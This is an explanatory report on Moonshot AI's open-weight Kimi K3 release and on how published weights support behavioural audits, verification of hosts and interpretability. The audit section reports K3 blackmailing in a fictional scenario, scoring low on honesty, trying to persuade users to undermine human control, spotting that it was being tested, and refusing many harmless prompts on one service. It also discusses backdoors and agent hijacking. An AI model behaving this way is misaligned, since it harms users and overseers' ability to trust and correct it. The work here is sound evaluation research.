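# Open-weight release of a frontier-level language model: what published weights allow in auditing, reuse and distillation, and what they do not

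## What a developer publishes when it releases a model's weights

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and most other developers of the strongest systems keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Others, many of them in China, publish theirs. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, test it, study its internal workings, alter it, or use it to train other models. The developer usually keeps the training data and process private. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3, which became the largest open-weight model to date and one of the few to score close to the best closed models.

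### How training produces the weights

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks, and K3's vocabulary has roughly 160,000 of them. To write a sentence, a computer runs the model, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

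The model's architecture and weights determine those probabilities. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has and which operations happen in which order. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in those operations. Engineers design the architecture. The weights start out random, and training sets their final values.

The long first stage is pretraining. The training program takes a stretch of text from a very large corpus, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. The quantity it drives down is the average negative log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, with the sign reversed):

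L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and T for the number of tokens. Moonshot pretrained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* summarises Moonshot's account of this stage for K3. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on examples of instructions and long tasks carried out well. Earlier Kimi models had written many of these examples. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. It did this for three broad domains at three levels of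 effort, which produced nine specialised models. It merged them by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In this variant, the student wrote its own answers, and training rewarded it for each token to which the relevant teacher gave a higher probability than the student had.

All of this training changes the same set of weights. The weight file contains the result of trillions of small adjustments, but no record of which text caused which adjustment. This determines much of what outsiders can and cannot do with published weights.

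### What a release can contain

Running a model requires its weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer and inference code. The weights are numbers stored in large files. The configuration file gives the dimensions of the architecture. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and converts them to the index numbers the model uses. The inference code performs the calculation and puts conversations in the format used in training.

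Rebuilding the model, or checking how the developer built it, takes much more than the weights: the training code, the training data, and the developer's recipe for filtering and mixing that data. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, also help because a series of them lets someone examine one stretch of training without repeating all of it. Most large releases also include a technical report written by the developer, who decides how much to disclose.

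How open a model is depends on which of these parts the developer publishes. Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back, which researchers call black-box access. An open-weight model also allows white-box access, which means access to the weights and to the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A model with published weights is called open-weight whatever else the developer withholds and whatever the licence says.

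A model needs more than published weights to count as open source under the AI definition that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released in October 2024. OSI is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its AI definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe that data and say where others can get any data that is public or for sale. This compromise was controversial because a description of the data is not enough to repeat the training. Developers of fully open models publish the weights, data, training code and training recipe.

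Everyday usage is looser. *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, an announcement by Beijing Fabu on the city government's website, calls K3 "open-source". Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot itself consistently writes "open weight", and that its licence obliges large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which would rule out the OSI label whatever Moonshot did about the data.

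K3 is typical in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe that OSI's open-source AI definition requires. (The report prints the ten points of OSI's older software definition next to this finding, but none of those concerns training data.) The finding covers only prominent models, but some developers do publish data. The report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

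Until recently, fully open models were clearly less capable than the best open-weight ones. *K2-V2* (2025), by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, presents what was then the strongest fully open model (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) and places it near Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model already some months old. The gap has since narrowed. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reports a fully open model with 375 billion parameters that ranks first or second among open-weight models on most coding benchmarks and most agentic ones, which test multi-step tasks with tools. Scientific reasoning remains a weakness. The paper's comparison also seems to omit Moonshot's K3. It puts GLM-5.2 far ahead of every other open-weight model on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, but Moonshot reports a score of 23.4 for K3 and 20.9 for GLM-5.2.

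### The Kimi K3 release

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026 as a hosted service only. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it published them that day on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. For eleven days, outsiders could query the model but not inspect its weights, and they knew its size only in part. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), a newsletter article, listed the number of active parameters as undisclosed and gave an estimate of 50 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives the true figure, 104 billion.

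Active parameters matter because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 2.8 trillion parameters are in blocks called experts, and all but one of its 93 layers have 896 of them. For each token, a small routing component in each of these layers selects 16 experts to use, so only about 4 percent of the model's weights take part in computing any one token. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use a different 16 experts.

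The download holds 118 files and 1.56 terabytes. Set against the list of things a release can contain, it looks like this:

| Part of a release | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, in 96 files |
| Configuration | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Yes, in Moonshot's own format |
| Inference code | Yes, with further code for public inference engines |
| Training code | Separate components only |
| Training data | No |
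| Base or intermediate checkpoints | None on the model card |
| Technical report | Yes, 47 pages |

The configuration file is a few kilobytes long and contains a good deal of information about the model, including its layer structure. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access earlier text, uses K3's file to count 69 layers that carry a running summary of fixed size and 24 that can access every earlier token. Nobody had to trust a description of the structure, because a wrong configuration would not run with the weights.

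Moonshot released some infrastructure code with K3 but not the program that trained the model, although the K3 licence names training code among the materials it covers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast attention routines, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models and tools for running agents at scale. *Kimi K3*, an outside inventory of the release by Diogenes / Oratis, counts six engineering repositories under the permissive MIT and Apache licences, two of which K3 itself wrote as demonstrations. These are useful to anyone building a large model, but the release has no program that joins them into K3's own training run. Neurohive also concludes that Moonshot opened the weights and some code but not a reproducible pipeline.

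Moonshot describes how it collected the training datasets but does not release them. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes part of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 to "refined training and data recipes". Unlike K2's abstract, it does not give a token count.

In *Kimi K3*, the programmer Rots (2026) tested how much of the model can be rebuilt from the report alone by writing an independent implementation of the architecture. His version has 2.778 trillion parameters against the report's 2.78 trillion, so the report specifies the model's shape very closely, although he had to choose values for nine fields that its architecture table left unspecified. He rules out reproducing any of K3's benchmark scores because the training corpora are proprietary, and the demonstration model he trained has under 20 million parameters. Anyone can now build a model with K3's architecture,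 but only Moonshot could produce the same weights by training, so everyone else has to download them.

### What it takes to run K3

The size of the download shows how Moonshot stored the weights. A terabyte is a trillion bytes and a byte is eight bits, so

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 2.8 × 10¹² parameters ≈ 4.5 bits per parameter.

Developers usually train models with 16 bits or more per weight. Moonshot rounded most of K3's weights to a four-bit format called MXFP4, in which every 32 weights also share an eight-bit scale factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The released weights take up more space than that average implies because, according to Neurohive, only the experts use the four-bit format and everything else keeps higher precision. If everything else uses 16 bits, about 2 percent of the parameters, some 50 billion, would account for the difference. Moonshot trained the model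 with the rounding in place from the start of post-training, so the rounded weights are the ones it intended people to use, and the benchmark scores do not refer to a more precise version kept in-house.

Such models run on accelerators, which are specialised chips, usually GPUs. A common type in data centres has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1,560 gigabytes of weights fill twenty of them. That leaves almost no room for the working memory each conversation needs, which grows with the length of the text, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. Newer chips have more memory, so the minimum number is smaller. Dell lists K3 as compatible with a server built around NVIDIA's B300, and the eight chips in one such server, with 288 gigabytes each, can hold the weights with room left over. A top gaming card with 32 gigabytes could hold about a fiftieth of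 the weights.

The organizations that can run K3 themselves are cloud companies, large firms, government laboratories, and research groups with a cluster or the money to rent one. Everyone else depends on someone else's server, though not necessarily Moonshot's. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price. A user who distrusts one host can move to another, which no customer of a purely closed model can do.

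### How close the open models are

The "frontier" is the set of most capable models at a given time, and a "frontier-competitive" model performs close to that level. Moonshot ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every other model it tested. Independent scores at launch were consistent with this ranking. On the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57, Sol 59 and Fable 5 60. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.

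The composite score hides a lot of variation between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, Moonshot reports 88.3 for K3 and 88.8 for Sol, effectively a tie, but on CritPt it reports 23.4 for K3 and 32.3 for Sol. Some of K3's wins also deserve less weight. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, but Fable 5 went into fallback on 35 percent of the tasks, which Moonshot notes may have lowered its score.

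A common way to put the distance in one number is to express it in months. An assessor gives the open model a score, finds the closed model that first reached that score, and counts the time between the two releases. To combine many benchmarks into one score, assessors borrow item response theory from educational testing, where each model has an ability a, each task a difficulty d, and the two together determine the chance p of success. On the scale that the US government's testers use, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so in its simplest form

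p / (1 − p) = 10^((a − d)/400).

Two organisations publish the best-known estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks AI progress with an aggregate score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests individual models, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) also reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which cover only computer security.

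| Assessor | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The leaders since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK institute, in Clark, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

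Epoch's and CAISI's estimates of the overall gap differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch averages over whichever open models led at the time, while CAISI's estimate of eight months is for a single model. CAISI's estimate fell to six months when it tested a stronger model.

The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the rest. CAISI includes tests that developers have never seen, among them PortBench, its own test of translating programs between languages. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on PortBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, they scored 75.3 and 81.0. If the scores are read as success rates, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, but only 1.4 times on SWE-Bench Verified. These ratios correspond to gaps of about 280 and 60 points on CAISI's scale, so a single private benchmark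 can change the total substantially. The gap may be wider on PortBench because open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, or because the answers to those tests have leaked into the training data. GLM-5.2 may also simply be bad at translating programs. One benchmark is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and outsiders cannot check because its tasks are secret.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects to both sets of numbers. Epoch and CAISI test coding with a bare command line and a fixed token budget, but developers train their models to work inside fuller agent software such as Claude Code. A model that depends heavily on that software will look worse in the tests than in use. *How far behind are open models?* identifies a separate statistical bias. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and if testers run more closed models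 than open ones, closed models will get more of these lucky runs, which makes the gap look longer.

Months are also an awkward unit for measuring the lag when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi guesses that K3 is six months behind, and at least four, and adds that more progress now happens in a month than it used to. CAISI has published no overall figure for K3. It and UK AISI tested the model together only on cyber tasks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

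On this evidence, a frontier-competitive open-weight model in 2026 matches closed models released roughly four to eight months earlier, and on some tasks there is no gap. The leading open model varies by field. K3 ranked first among open models on general measures when it came out. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was ahead in Epoch's cyber index, and K2-Horizon, whose data is also published, has been a contender on agentic work since November. At the start of September, Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models held the next four. Newer closed models have appeared since, so K3's three-point deficit from the summer of 2026 probably understates the gap at the end of the year.

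## What outsiders can learn by running the model

The simplest thing to do with a published model is to run it. In a behavioural audit, the auditor chooses inputs, collects the model's outputs and compares them with a claim about the model. The claim may concern ability, such as the share of a set of programming problems the model can solve, or conduct, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. Customers of a closed model can also do this, since it does not require seeing the model's internals, but having the weights removes several obstacles they face.

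### What weights add to access through a service

A developer can adjust or replace a hosted model at any time, and nobody can then repeat an earlier test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists a base that providers cannot change or withdraw among the benefits of open weights. Two auditors can also compare checksums of their weight files to confirm that they tested the same model.

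Many hosted models sit behind filters, separate programs that block some requests and replies, which can ruin a measurement. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) put 1,273 questions on hazardous biology to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the provider blocked 757 of them. The model scored 26.4 percent when the blocked questions were counted as wrong, and 65.1 percent on the questions that got through. Providers can also revoke a tester's access, as OpenAI did for "prohibitive biological use" after Agarwal sent the same benchmark through his access key. An auditor who runs the weights privately has no account that a provider can close, and only the computing bill limits the number of queries.

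Many services return nothing but text. Someone with the weights can also read off the log-probability of every token, and adding these up gives the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Having the weights helps auditors measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful reply once in a million attempts, an auditor who can only sample will need about a million attempts to see it, while one with the weights can calculate its probability in a single pass. However, the calculation covers only the wordings the auditor thought of, and a harmful reply can be worded in countless ways.

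Auditors who run the model on their own hardware can also fix the software, the random seed and the order of the arithmetic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same output. They can keep their tests secret, whereas prompts for a hosted model pass through the host's servers, where the host could recognise a test or later train on it. CAISI avoided this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It warns that Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

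### The government test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they had to use a hosted copy. One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, the highest being arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

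One number in the table, the average ExploitBench score of the top American models, comes from a newspaper report, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Top US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
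| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them. The simulated network also had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

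Some of these numbers are imprecise. One success in ten attempts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 45 percent for the true success rate. The eight-point gap between K3 and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is based on more data, but CAISI's own report from two weeks earlier listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points may come from the set-up.

The agencies reached these results without the weights, but relying on hosted access limited the range of their tests. They ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which makes it less certain than their estimates for other models. They do not explain those specifics. One plausible reason is that they were reluctant to send secret test material to someone else's servers.

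The need for weights is therefore easy to overstate. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained successor to K3, in October 2026, the model was available as a service but its weights were not yet published. Any customer could have run a public benchmark on it, as the agencies had done with K3, although Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark scores until the weights came out. Nobody could yet check whether the weights Moonshot had promised would be the same model.

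AISI had said in July that it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Its December result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers K3's successor. The test used three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to rank them. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. A hosted copy was evidently good enough for measuring capability, since AISI ran the model through an API (the interface through which programs query a hosted model) even though Moonshot had published the weights in November, as *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

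### Filling gaps in the developer's own testing

Developers choose which results to publish. Z.ai reported strong coding scores for GLM-5.2 but nothing on hacking ability, safeguards, or agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working. CAISI tested all three. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that its own installation worked, because it could otherwise have mistaken a fault in its servers for a weakness in the model.

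GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building exploits. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, but an automated search for new attacks needed fewer attempts to break it than to break the closed American models.

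CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai shipped it and someone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. An audit of an open-weight model's refusals therefore applies only to the unmodified version, whereas an audit of a closed model's refusals applies to the version its users will get.

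Agarwal ran a similar test on K3 in August, after the weights were released. He tested its conduct, including honesty, persuasion and blackmail, rather than the hacking ability covered by the government test. He used K3 both through Moonshot's own service, with the filter and the model's reasoning on, and through the cloud company Together, which ran the official weights with no filter and with reasoning off.

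| Measure | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Together, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

These differences are very large, but each comparison changes the host, the filter and the reasoning setting at once. The refusals are the easiest to explain, because most of the harmless prompts that "failed" at Moonshot returned an empty reply, which suggests that the filter blocked them. For blackmail and honesty, either the filter or the reasoning setting could be responsible, and a third run with reasoning on and no filter would have helped to separate them. One person conducted the audit, and the refusal figures in its appendix do not match those in its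 main text. Still, it shows that a single score for "Kimi K3" can depend mostly on how the model is served.

Agarwal found another problem, which affects every behavioural audit. In each of 100 blackmail-type episodes that he read himself, K3 wrote that it was being tested. It quoted the name of the test in 42 of them and named Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the scenario, in 53. Its training data probably included descriptions of the test. Its behaviour in these episodes may be a poor guide to its behaviour when nothing looks like a test.

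### Why the same weights behave differently at different hosts

Few people can run K3 themselves, so most audits of it will use a copy on someone else's machines, as Agarwal's did. Hosts that start from the same file can still serve noticeably different models.

One reason is quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. It slightly shifts the probability of each token, and one different token early in a long answer can change everything after it. For GLM-5.2, CAISI chose an eight-bit version over the 16-bit original because Z.ai itself seemed to serve the eight-bit one. K3's weights are mostly four-bit already, so hosts have less to gain from rounding them further.

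The chat template, which marks where the system's instructions end and the user's message begins, can also affect a model's results. If a host gets it slightly wrong, the model receives text in a format it was not trained on. The wording of prompts matters too. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

Hosts also choose the sampling settings, the most important of which is temperature. The model gives each possible token a raw score ℓ, and the host converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(ℓ/T), where T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, so replies vary less. Hosts may also exclude unlikely tokens or penalise tokens that have already appeared, often without telling customers.

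Tests can also reveal bugs in how a host runs a model. Moonshot released a testing tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6, an earlier model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company had "learned the hard way" that publishing a model does not ensure that others run it correctly. The tool runs a set of benchmarks on a host and compares the scores with those from Moonshot's own service. K2.6 scored 98.4 percent on a mathematics competition on Moonshot's service, with replies of up to 98,304 tokens, and a host that cuts off or garbles long replies should score visibly lower. The tool is useful for catching faults, but users have to trust the reference scores, which come from Moonshot.

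### Testing whether a host runs the model it names

Customers pay for a model by name but see only its replies, so a host can save money by quietly serving a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant and another developer's model. Customers have little to compare the replies with if the model is closed, but if its weights are published, they can generate replies themselves and check whether the host's replies look like samples from the same distribution.

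Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. The auditor picks a set of prompts. The main set had 25, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages.
2. The auditor collects ten replies to each prompt from the host and ten from the reference weights, at the same temperature.
3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character. This gives three averages: the similarity of reference replies to each other (R), of the host's replies to each other (H), and of the host's replies to reference replies (C).
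4. The distance between the two models is R + H − 2C. If the models are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.
5. To find out how far from zero chance alone can push it, the auditor draws two batches from the reference weights, computes their distance, and repeats this many times. If the host's distance is larger than all but 1 percent of these, the auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same.

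Suppose reference replies match each other at 10 percent of positions, the host's replies match each other at 14 percent, and replies from the two sources match at 9 percent. The distance is then 10 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 6 percentage points. A host whose replies are unusually uniform would produce this pattern.

In simulations with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models in a median of 77 percent of trials. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's copies failed every test, and the output of its Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together's copies passed every test, though the paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded the company. These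 results are too old to be a basis for choosing a host now.

A failed test also does not prove cheating. The host may have quantized the model, used a different temperature or made a mistake. A test for substitution must ignore such honest differences, which is hard. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a host that sends 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model. It adapts both Gao's test and a newer one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each of the host's replies among many from a trusted local copy. With thresholds set high enough to clear honest hosts with various settings, neither test detected this substitution with 200 requests.

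Their own method uses the full token probabilities, so it needs the weights. For each reply, it measures how surprising the tokens are to the claimed model, compared with what that model would produce on average:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the negative log-probability of the token that appeared at position t, Hₜ is its expected value under the claimed model, and σₜ² is its variance. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores of all the replies balance around zero. This removes differences that affect every reply, such as an unusual sampling setting. Replies from a substitute should still stand out, so the auditor counts those with z above 3 and compares that count with the count under honest settings.

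The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent on 26 honest hosted copies. With 200 requests, it caught 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The only case in which it never detected 10 percent substitution was when the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, as served by its developer with default settings. It rarely detected 25 percent substitution in that case. A host that wanted to cheat could choose a substitute that the method is unlikely to detect.

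The API-TAIL experiments used models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. To apply the method to K3, an auditor would have to run the model locally, and it is about a hundred times larger. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a local run by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers are stable but often wrong in characteristic ways. The auditor records the answers from a trusted copy once and then compares other hosts' answers with them. The method also works for closed models. It flagged 7 of 28 services as inconsistent with the model they named. The auditor does have to find a copy to trust, which for K3 will usually mean Moonshot's own.

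### What zero failures can establish

Suppose an auditor has the right model, runs it thousands of times and sees no harmful behaviour. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

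The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. For a service that handles ten million requests a day, that result is consistent with anything from zero to about 10,000 failures a day.

The auditor would need 30 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day. This is feasible with short questions and a small model. API-TAIL reports paying at most 16 cents per 200 requests, and at that rate the trials would cost about $24,000. Long tasks cost far more. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so even 3,000 runs would cost about $138,000, and 30 million would cost over a billion dollars. Audits of agents are therefore small, and their bounds are weak. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's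 41 vulnerabilities, but even if these were a random sample of such vulnerabilities, its true success rate could be as high as 7 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure, but automated graders read most of the replies in large audits. When Agarwal checked two such graders on whether K3 had recognised a test, one missed 7 of 100 cases and the other missed 27. If a grader missed 27 percent of failures at random, 3,000 trials with no detected failures would give a bound of 0.14 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

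The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test, and running more trials does not change that. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. They agreed 7 percent of the time in English and about 26 percent in Chinese. An English audit with a million questions could have had a very narrow margin of error and still been wrong for people using the model in Chinese. People trying to misuse a model produce inputs even less like a random sample, because they keep rewording a request until something works. The extreme case is a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a string no tester would think to type, the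 model can pass any number of ordinary trials without showing that behaviour.

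## What outsiders can learn by looking inside the model

Published weights also let an auditor study how the model computes a reply from a prompt, without waiting for a harmful reply to appear. Researchers call this interpretability, and its tools now run on models with a trillion parameters. It is less clear whether these tools help auditors find things that ordinary questioning would miss.

### Reading and changing activations

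The activations that auditors examine most often are lists of several thousand numbers. Each token has one list, which every layer updates. Anyone with the weights can save these lists at any layer for any prompt.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. An auditor collects activations from two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

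p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out near 1 when the activation h belongs to the first kind and near 0 when it belongs to the second. Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested lie detection on the Chinese Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they do have the facts. Probes trained on unrelated data could pick out the false answers. However, simply asking the censored model to judge its own answers came close to the best result the researchers thought possible, which they got from an uncensored model. The main advantage of the probes was that they cost less.

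A probe finds only what the auditor trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and breaks activations down into features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. It works like this:

1. The auditor runs the model on a large body of text and saves the activation h at one layer for every token.
2. A small network converts each h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero:

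   f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ),  ĥ = W_d f + b_d

3. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this loss small:

   ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.
4. The auditor collects the passages in which each feature is strongest and labels the feature by what those passages have in common.
5. To test a label, the auditor adds a multiple of the feature's direction dᵢ (column i of W_d) to the activations while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αdᵢ. If the label is right, the output should change accordingly.

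The last step is called steering. It also works with directions from other sources, such as the average difference between the model's activations on honest and dishonest replies.

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model from 2025. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up 33 terabytes after compression. A simple implementation, running at 100 tokens per second, would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified a public inference engine to process 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-GPU machine, so ten of these machines could do the job in six hours. It then used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. A project like this is too large for a hobbyist but feasible for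 a company or a well-funded laboratory. The features cover only one layer, and the post does not report how completely they describe the model.

Outsiders have also looked inside K3, on a smaller scale. The hosting company Fireworks AI built a "J-lens", which lists the words that the model's internal state at a given point makes it more likely to produce. The company fitted the lens on 14 passages, tested it on ten other prompts, and found the same kinds of signals in K3 as in a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. With only ten test prompts, this was a demonstration of the method and too small to count as an audit.

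### Comparing two models

Auditors often want to know how a new model differs from one they already understand. Comparing the internals of two models is called model diffing. One method uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the features into a shared set S and two private sets, A and B. Training minimises

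‖h_A − ĥ_A(S, A)‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B(S, B)‖²

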